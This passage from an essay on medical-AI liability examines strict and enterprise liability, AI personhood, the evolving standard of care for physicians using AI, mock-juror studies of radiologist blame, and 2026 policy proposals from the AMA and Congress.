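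One reply is that strict liability has other purposes, including compensating patients and spreading costs. The woman needs money for treatment whether or not anyone could have prevented the error. The developer can spread that cost over everyone who uses the product. If its system reads two million scans a year and the expected damages come to $10 million, it can add $5 to the price of each reading. It needs to know only roughly how many scans the system will misread, not which ones, and testing can provide an estimate. No such estimate exists for a new kind of harm, so Bathaee's doubt about calibrating risk is sound in that case.

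The objection also rests on a narrow view of precautions. Bryan Choi, whom Chan cites, argued for "crashworthy" software, by analogy with cars that protect people in a crash whatever caused it. A developer that does not know which tumour its system will miss can still have it send doubtful images to a second radiologist. Andrzej Rapaczynski suggested asking who is most likely to make the product safer in future, even if nobody can yet say how. For errors inside the model, that is probably the developer, since a hospital cannot retrain it.

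Bathaee's objection leaves open whether it is fair to make a company pay if it did nothing wrong. Chan draws on Gregory Keating, who says that a company may be justified in running a risk but still does wrong if it refuses to repair the harm that follows. John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky reply that a patient suing under strict liability does not have to prove any such refusal, so the refusal can't be the wrong she is suing over. Keating answers that the duty to repair arises as soon as the harm happens, and a court steps in because the two sides cannot agree on what that duty requires. A simpler, practical point in the mammogram case is that the developer earns money from every scan, including the ones its system gets wrong, and the patient did nothing to cause the error.

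### Do the hospital and the doctor belong to the enterprise?

Vladeck's enterprise consists of the companies that make the product. Chan developed the idea for clinical AI, proposing that physicians and hospitals join manufacturers in one enterprise with strict liability. Chan argues that several people may each contribute to an injury without any of them having enough control to deserve all the blame, and that negligence and products liability focus too much on individuals to deal with this.

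The case for including hospitals is strong because they choose the equipment, hire staff and can restrict or withdraw a doctor's right to treat patients there. Chan adds that a hospital is uniquely placed to set up a system for reporting AI errors without punishing those who report them, and to train new users with simulations. The idea that hospitals should be liable for what happens inside them predates medical AI. A 1991 study for the American Law Institute argued that a hospital team could pool its knowledge to guard against the occasional failures of even the best doctors.

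Chan includes physicians because they benefit from using AI, so it is fair, at least on its face, to hold them liable too. This is harder to accept. If the radiologist misses the tumour on the faint image, she owes nothing under ordinary negligence law when she read it on her own, but strict liability could make her pay when she used the AI. She would then have a reason to leave the AI off even if it found more cancers overall, which is what worries people who think doctors are too reluctant to use it.

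A hospital could remove much of that pressure by agreeing to pay the radiologist's share. Chan notes that some employers, including the federal health system for veterans, already choose to assume liability for their staff's negligence. But if hospitals will pay doctors' shares anyway, the enterprise could leave out individual doctors, and ordinary malpractice claims could be reserved for real carelessness.

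Allain's earlier plan combined the two reforms. The AI, as a legal person, would form an enterprise with its owner and the physicians involved, but only after a panel of experts had ruled out a hardware failure. Chan objected that the panel's review could take so much time and money that patients would be less certain of receiving any compensation.

### Who pays in the 2019 paper, and who pays in 2021?

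Sullivan and Schweikart wrote that everyone involved in using and implementing an AI system should bear some responsibility for an injury, without any finding of fault. This seems to include the hospital that runs the mammogram reader, and perhaps the radiologist. They credited the idea to Vladeck, but their version was closer to Chan's. They also said users might help pay for the AI's insurance, which they counted in favour of personhood because the developers would not bear the whole cost.

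Two years later Schweikart concluded that personhood and common enterprise liability both put most of the liability and risk on developers. He said he was expanding on the earlier paper but did not mention that he now seemed to place the burden of these reforms on different people.

The later version follows Vladeck more closely on common enterprise liability, since it quotes his description of companies that design, program and manufacture a product. If the enterprise includes only those companies, developers carry the liability. The earlier paper is stronger on personhood, because Schweikart's 2021 footnote cites Allain's proposal that the AI's owner should pay for the insurance. The owner may well be a hospital, in which case most of the direct cost falls on the hospital.

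Neither reform inherently favours doctors or developers. A legislature would have to decide who belongs to the enterprise, who pays the premiums and whether the patient can still sue anyone else. Those decisions would settle most of the dispute that Schweikart predicts between developers and physicians.

### An insured AI company and an unlicensed AI doctor

By late 2026 there was some movement towards insurance and shared liability. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, Tanner (2026) reported that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, described a "standoff" between hospitals and leading AI companies over who will control AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) and who will be responsible for them. Anderson said that in most states the healthcare provider is liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool. One exception might be Utah,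 where he said the state was weighing shared liability. His example was a company called Doctronic, which is running a trial there in which AI helps to renew prescriptions, and which has taken out malpractice insurance.

Anderson thought this might be a sign that more technology companies will accept some liability. Such insurance has been unusual for technology companies. According to a 2018 article that Chan cites, their standard policies for professional errors covered financial loss but not bodily injury, and only a few insurers had begun to offer more. Still, one company's policy is weak evidence of a trend. "Shared liability" may also mean only that each party pays for its own mistakes, which is much less than Vladeck proposed.

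Doctronic's insurance does not make its software a legal person. An insurer promises to pay certain claims if the policyholder is liable, and a company can buy a policy because it is already a legal person. Insurance also does not give anyone permission to practise medicine, which requires a state licence.

In November 2026, the AMA announced a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. The AMA said this drew "a clear line" between AI as a tool that supports healthcare and the practice of medicine. In June, its delegates had adopted policies that, according to the AMA, call for AI to be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. The association did not entirely rule out a larger role for AI. In October, Bruce (2026) reported in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* that the association had published a framework for AI agents, with four questions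 to guide decisions about liability and licensing.

The November policy is a professional association's position and does not bind the states that issue licences. It conflicts with one part of the 2019 paper, in which Sullivan and Schweikart borrowed Allain's suggestion that the law should treat an insured AI system the "same as any other physician". But a legislature could follow the AMA on licensing and still let patients sue an AI system, just as they can sue a hospital that has no physician's licence. A patient harmed by one of Doctronic's renewals can already sue the company. The insurance may help pay any damages, but she would still have to prove her case.

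## What will the law expect of doctors who use AI?

Courts could also keep the present defendants but change what counts as careful medicine. Schweikart calls this third reform "possibly the most natural solution". He does not spell out why, but courts in malpractice cases judge a doctor against her peers, so the standard changes when her peers change how they work. Juries did not need a new statute, for example, to consider whether a reasonable doctor would have ordered an MRI scan. A new standard of care can develop through ordinary lawsuits, whereas AI personhood requires a new kind of defendant and common enterprise liability stretches an old doctrine.

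Its effect is limited, though, because the standard of care determines only whether the doctor was in breach. The woman with the very faint tumour would still lose her case against a radiologist who had made every check that a stricter standard required.

### Custom, and the time before there is one

Schweikart takes the background from Michael Greenberg's 2009 work on malpractice and new medical devices. Courts traditionally deferred to custom, so a doctor who treated a patient the way doctors in the region usually did had not breached the standard of care. A new device has no customary use, so the standard is least clear when doctors are deciding whether to adopt it.

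Price expected the standard for black-box medicine to develop "organically" from what doctors do. But the process is circular, he noted, because doctors adjust their practice to what they think the law expects. Early habits could therefore have a large effect on the standard. If the first radiologists to use a system are too busy to check its "clear" readings, their lawyers will later describe skipping the check as normal practice. Price noted that legislatures, judges and professional bodies can also shape the standard. A radiology society could issue a guideline on when to re-read a scan that the software has flagged, and courts could consult it long before doctors had settled on a custom.

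Custom also protects doctors less than it once did. In 2024 the American Law Institute, which writes the Restatements, approved a new one on medical malpractice. It moves away from strict reliance on custom and sets the standard as the care that similar providers would regard as competent, so a jury could find that a common practice fell short. Under that approach, how many other doctors use AI would not by itself decide whether a doctor was careless to use it or to avoid it. The Restatement doesn't bind state courts, which can adopt it or keep their own rules.

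For the cases Schweikart had in mind, there may not be much custom to consult anyway, since few doctors yet use AI for diagnosis.

### More checking for riskier advice

Price suggested that the amount of checking should depend on what could go wrong. If a black-box system recommends extra monitoring, an additional test or a widely used drug with few side effects, such as aspirin, the doctor might not have to check the recommendation. If it recommends a higher dose of a powerful drug, or withholding such a drug when other evidence favours it, she might need some validation before relying on the recommendation.

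This rule is attractive because a doctor can apply it without knowing how the software works. She needs to know what the treatment does to people, which is her job. The rule also doesn't require her to investigate every minor suggestion, which would use up the time AI is supposed to save.

It is hard to decide which advice is low-risk. Aspirin can cause serious bleeding in some patients, and an extra test can lead to a biopsy that a healthy woman did not need. The risk of advice to do nothing is easy to underrate. When the mammogram system marks an image as clear, the patient gets no drug or surgery, but the reading may delay her cancer treatment by eighteen months. Price's point about withholding a powerful drug suggests he would count such a reading as risky. A court that considered only the danger of the recommended action would miss this risk.

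### What can a doctor check?

Greenberg thought a doctor considering a new device might have to read all the clinical trial information on its risks and benefits, follow the label and get training where appropriate. Schweikart adds that doctors should learn how an AI system was developed and whether it suits their own patients. He expects the standard of care to require this kind of due diligence for any AI a doctor uses.

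Doctors can do this without understanding how the system works internally. A radiologist can ask who tested the mammogram system, how many cancers it missed, how well it performed on women with dense breasts, and whether the developer has changed the software since the tests. She can also record the cases where she and the system disagreed and check which was right. According to Ridley in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, Price and colleagues similarly advised doctors in a medical journal to learn when to apply an algorithm and how much confidence to place in it.

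From these checks she can learn how far to trust the system in general, but not whether it is right about a particular patient. With a mammogram, she can look at the image herself. Deep Patient is harder to check because a high liver cancer score comes with no medical reason for her to assess, but she can order a liver scan. Careful use of such a system may mostly mean confirming its output some other way before doing anything dangerous.

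The AMA wants more than this. In "AMA adopts new policy aimed at ensuring transparency in AI tools", it called for clinical AI that comes with safety and efficacy data and gives explanations doctors can interpret and act on. It is reasonable to demand the data, but the demand for explanations is more doubtful. A developer can add a readable justification to a black-box output even if the justification doesn't accurately describe how the system reached that output, and a doctor who found it persuasive might check the output less.

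According to the AMA, which opposed the rule, the federal health department's civil rights office already requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. This rule is anti-discrimination law and does not set the malpractice standard, but it resembles Schweikart's proposal in requiring effort rather than understanding.

Doctors differ in how much they can reasonably do to evaluate an AI system. A large hospital can test a system on thousands of its own scans, while a physician in a small practice may have little beyond the developer's brochure and a few published studies. Since the standard of care is what a reasonable doctor would do in the same circumstances, a court should expect less from her. But it would be odd to excuse her entirely if she used the system on children when it was labeled for adults only.

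### When ignoring the software looks careless

Doctors also risk liability by not relying on AI. Schweikart quotes Tobey and Cohen's warning that, as AI raises the achievable standard of care, failure to adopt it "may provide new sources of liability". He reads this as a warning to doctors who reject a recommendation, but it applies equally to doctors who never use the software. In its brief on state policy, the AMA treats both using AI and not using it as possible sources of liability.

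Helling v. Carey (1974) is an old precedent for liability of this kind. The Washington Supreme Court held two eye doctors negligent for not giving a young woman a pressure test for glaucoma, although their profession did not routinely test people under 40. The test was cheap and harmless, and she had lost much of her sight. Few courts have followed the decision, but a patient's lawyer could still argue that running a scan through an accurate program is today's equivalent of the pressure test.

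Results like Microsoft's will encourage that argument. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science*, and Microsoft AI described the results in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. The system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

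The standard in negligence law is what a reasonable physician would have done, not what the most accurate available system would have concluded, so those numbers do not set it. A doctor who missed one of the hard diagnoses could cite the study in her defence, since most of the physicians' answers were wrong too. Simulated cases also leave out much of what makes practice difficult, such as patients who forget symptoms and tests that come back late. A doctor can hardly be at fault for not using a system that her hospital doesn't have.

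The position could change if trials with real patients gave similar results and such systems became cheap and common. A medical expert could then testify that a competent doctor would have consulted one.

### Mock jurors and the missed brain bleed

There are few precedents on how AI affects a radiologist's liability, so researchers have turned to simulated cases. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published one such experiment in NEJM AI in May 2025. They recruited 1,334 American adults. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 of them read about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed that left the patient with irreversible brain damage, and 682 read about one sued for missing a fatal lung cancer.

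The researchers randomly divided each set of readers into five groups. One group read a version without AI. In two versions the AI also missed the abnormality, and in the other two it flagged the abnormality but the radiologist missed it. For each of these outcomes, one of the two groups also learned how often the AI made mistakes. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, and 2 Minute Medicine (2025) give most of the results. The table shows the percentage of participants in four of the five groups who sided with the patient.

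| What the participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, with its error rate | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist clearly fared worse when the AI system caught the abnormality she missed. An AI system that also missed it helped her little unless participants knew its error rate, because the small differences between the first two rows could easily be chance. The effect of knowing the error rate is also uncertain in the lung cancer case, where the drop was only about seven points with roughly 136 people in each group.

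The error rate in the third row is the false omission rate, the share of the AI's "clear" readings that are wrong. For scans the AI flagged, the researchers used the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are false alarms. AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, reports that support for the patient in the brain bleed case fell from 72.9 to 48.8 percent when the researchers told participants that this rate was 50 percent.

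The radiologist may not have deserved this leniency. If half of the AI's flags are correct, a flag means an even chance of a brain bleed, which is a very good reason to look again. On Price's approach, the radiologist would need to take more care because missing a bleed is dangerous, no matter how many false alarms the system raised. A lawyer for the patient could make that argument at trial, but the participants didn't hear it.

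The same group then tested whether it matters how the radiologist works with the AI. In the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with sudden neurological symptoms whose radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026).

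In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's finding available. In the other, she read it first without the AI and then again with it, and reached the same wrong conclusion. Participants were almost 50 percent more likely, in relative terms, to side with the patient after the single reading, according to Penn State Health News (2026). The study was published in Nature Health in March 2026.

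The patient's injury was the same in both versions, so the participants were responding to how carefully the radiologist reached her decision. This fits negligence law, which judges conduct, and it suggests that a documented second reading could help a doctor in court. The result does not show that double reading catches more bleeds. A hospital could adopt the routine mainly to impress juries, and the extra readings would take up radiologists' time. Bernstein has also warned of defensive medicine, in which doctors order scans and follow-up tests mainly to avoid being sued.

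Mock juries are a limited guide to what courts will do. Participants in the first experiment received far fewer details than real jurors, who hear experts from both sides and have to reach a verdict together. A judge may also keep an error rate out of evidence or end a weak case before trial, and many malpractice claims settle. The experiments concern radiologists who missed something, so they don't show what would happen to a doctor who followed an AI recommendation that proved wrong, which is the other half of the problem Schweikart discusses.

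### The fight over who pays

Schweikart predicted that the "next battle" would be between developers and physicians. That dispute has started, but it also involves hospitals, insurers and device makers.

The AMA had taken a position on liability well before 2026. Under an earlier set of its principles, described by Nashville Medical News, anyone who requires doctors to use an AI system must accept all liability for it, and developers of autonomous clinical AI must accept liability for its failures and misdiagnoses. In 2023, the association said it would work to keep physicians' liability limited and in line with "current legal approaches" (HIT Consultant, 2023).

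By late 2026 it wanted new law. On 29 October it published a framework that assigned separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, summarised its argument that doctors should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when so much of the technology's development and deployment is outside their control. Two weeks later, Bettelheim reported that the AMA was calling for federal and state legislation with three main parts:

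- Physicians would have protection from liability when an AI product injures a patient although they used it as intended.
- AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.
- Hospitals, insurers and technology vendors would be responsible for harmful errors if they had required the use of a particular product.

There is a good case for the third part, since a doctor who is required to use a system cannot avoid its risks by choosing a better one. The AMA gives the example of a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, where the doctor may be unable to check what data it was based on.

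The first part depends heavily on what "as intended" means. A doctor who used AI carefully is already not negligent, so the shield would mainly spare her the cost and worry of a lawsuit and the risk of a mistaken jury verdict. But a radiologist can use a mammogram reader exactly as the manual describes and still carelessly overlook an obvious tumour. If the shield covered that radiologist too, the patient would lose their best claim and would have to prove that the software was defective before the developer's insurance would help.

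The AMA represents doctors, and its proposals would move costs away from them. That doesn't make its arguments wrong, and some evidence suggests that people blame doctors too readily. In an article that Bettelheim quotes, Johns Hopkins researchers wrote that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people assume the operator controls the technology. They noted that people consistently saw doctors as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

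Vendors and healthcare providers also contest liability through their contracts, in which patients have no say. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reported that the October framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses, in which one party promises to cover another's losses. If a court orders a developer to pay $600,000 and the hospital has agreed to indemnify it, the hospital pays, whatever the court decided about fault. Lawyers at ArentFox Schiff note in *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* that vendors may resist giving broad indemnities to healthcare providers. In a KevinMD opinion piece (2026), the writer objected to terms that put all the risk of a model's mistakes on the clinician's licence, and argued that disclaimers acceptable for scheduling software are not acceptable for software that writes suicide risk assessments.

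Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI systems perform, because hospitals have trouble finding flaws in a black box. This would suit hospitals, but they choose the systems and have their own duties to patients. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, is focusing on regulation. It has urged the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating devices that use generative AI and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. Neither position settles who should compensate a harmed patient, though less monitoring would leave the patient with less evidence.

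Local doctors' groups also worry about AI that doctors did not choose. The Greater Louisville Medical Society submitted a resolution, *Protecting Physicians from Proprietary Clinical Artificial Intelligence Liability* (2026), to the Kentucky Medical Association for its August meeting. It begins with insurers' approval of treatments and their growing use of clinical AI. A doctor may have no contract with the company that made an insurer's software and no way to inspect the software.

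The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shift liability in the opposite direction from the AMA's proposals. It would protect AI developers from civil lawsuits over errors that arise when licensed professionals, including doctors, use their products to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish and update documentation of how its system works and where it fails. The protection would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, and professionals would remain responsible for their own judgment. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

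The documentation would give doctors some of what they need for due diligence, and the AMA wants similar disclosures. But under the bill, developers would get immunity in return for it, whereas the AMA wants them both to disclose their products' limits and to insure against the harm. The woman whose tumour no reasonable radiologist could have seen would have no claim against the radiologist, and the RISE Act would stop her from suing the developer. Her remaining hope would be to sue the hospital for choosing or maintaining the system badly.
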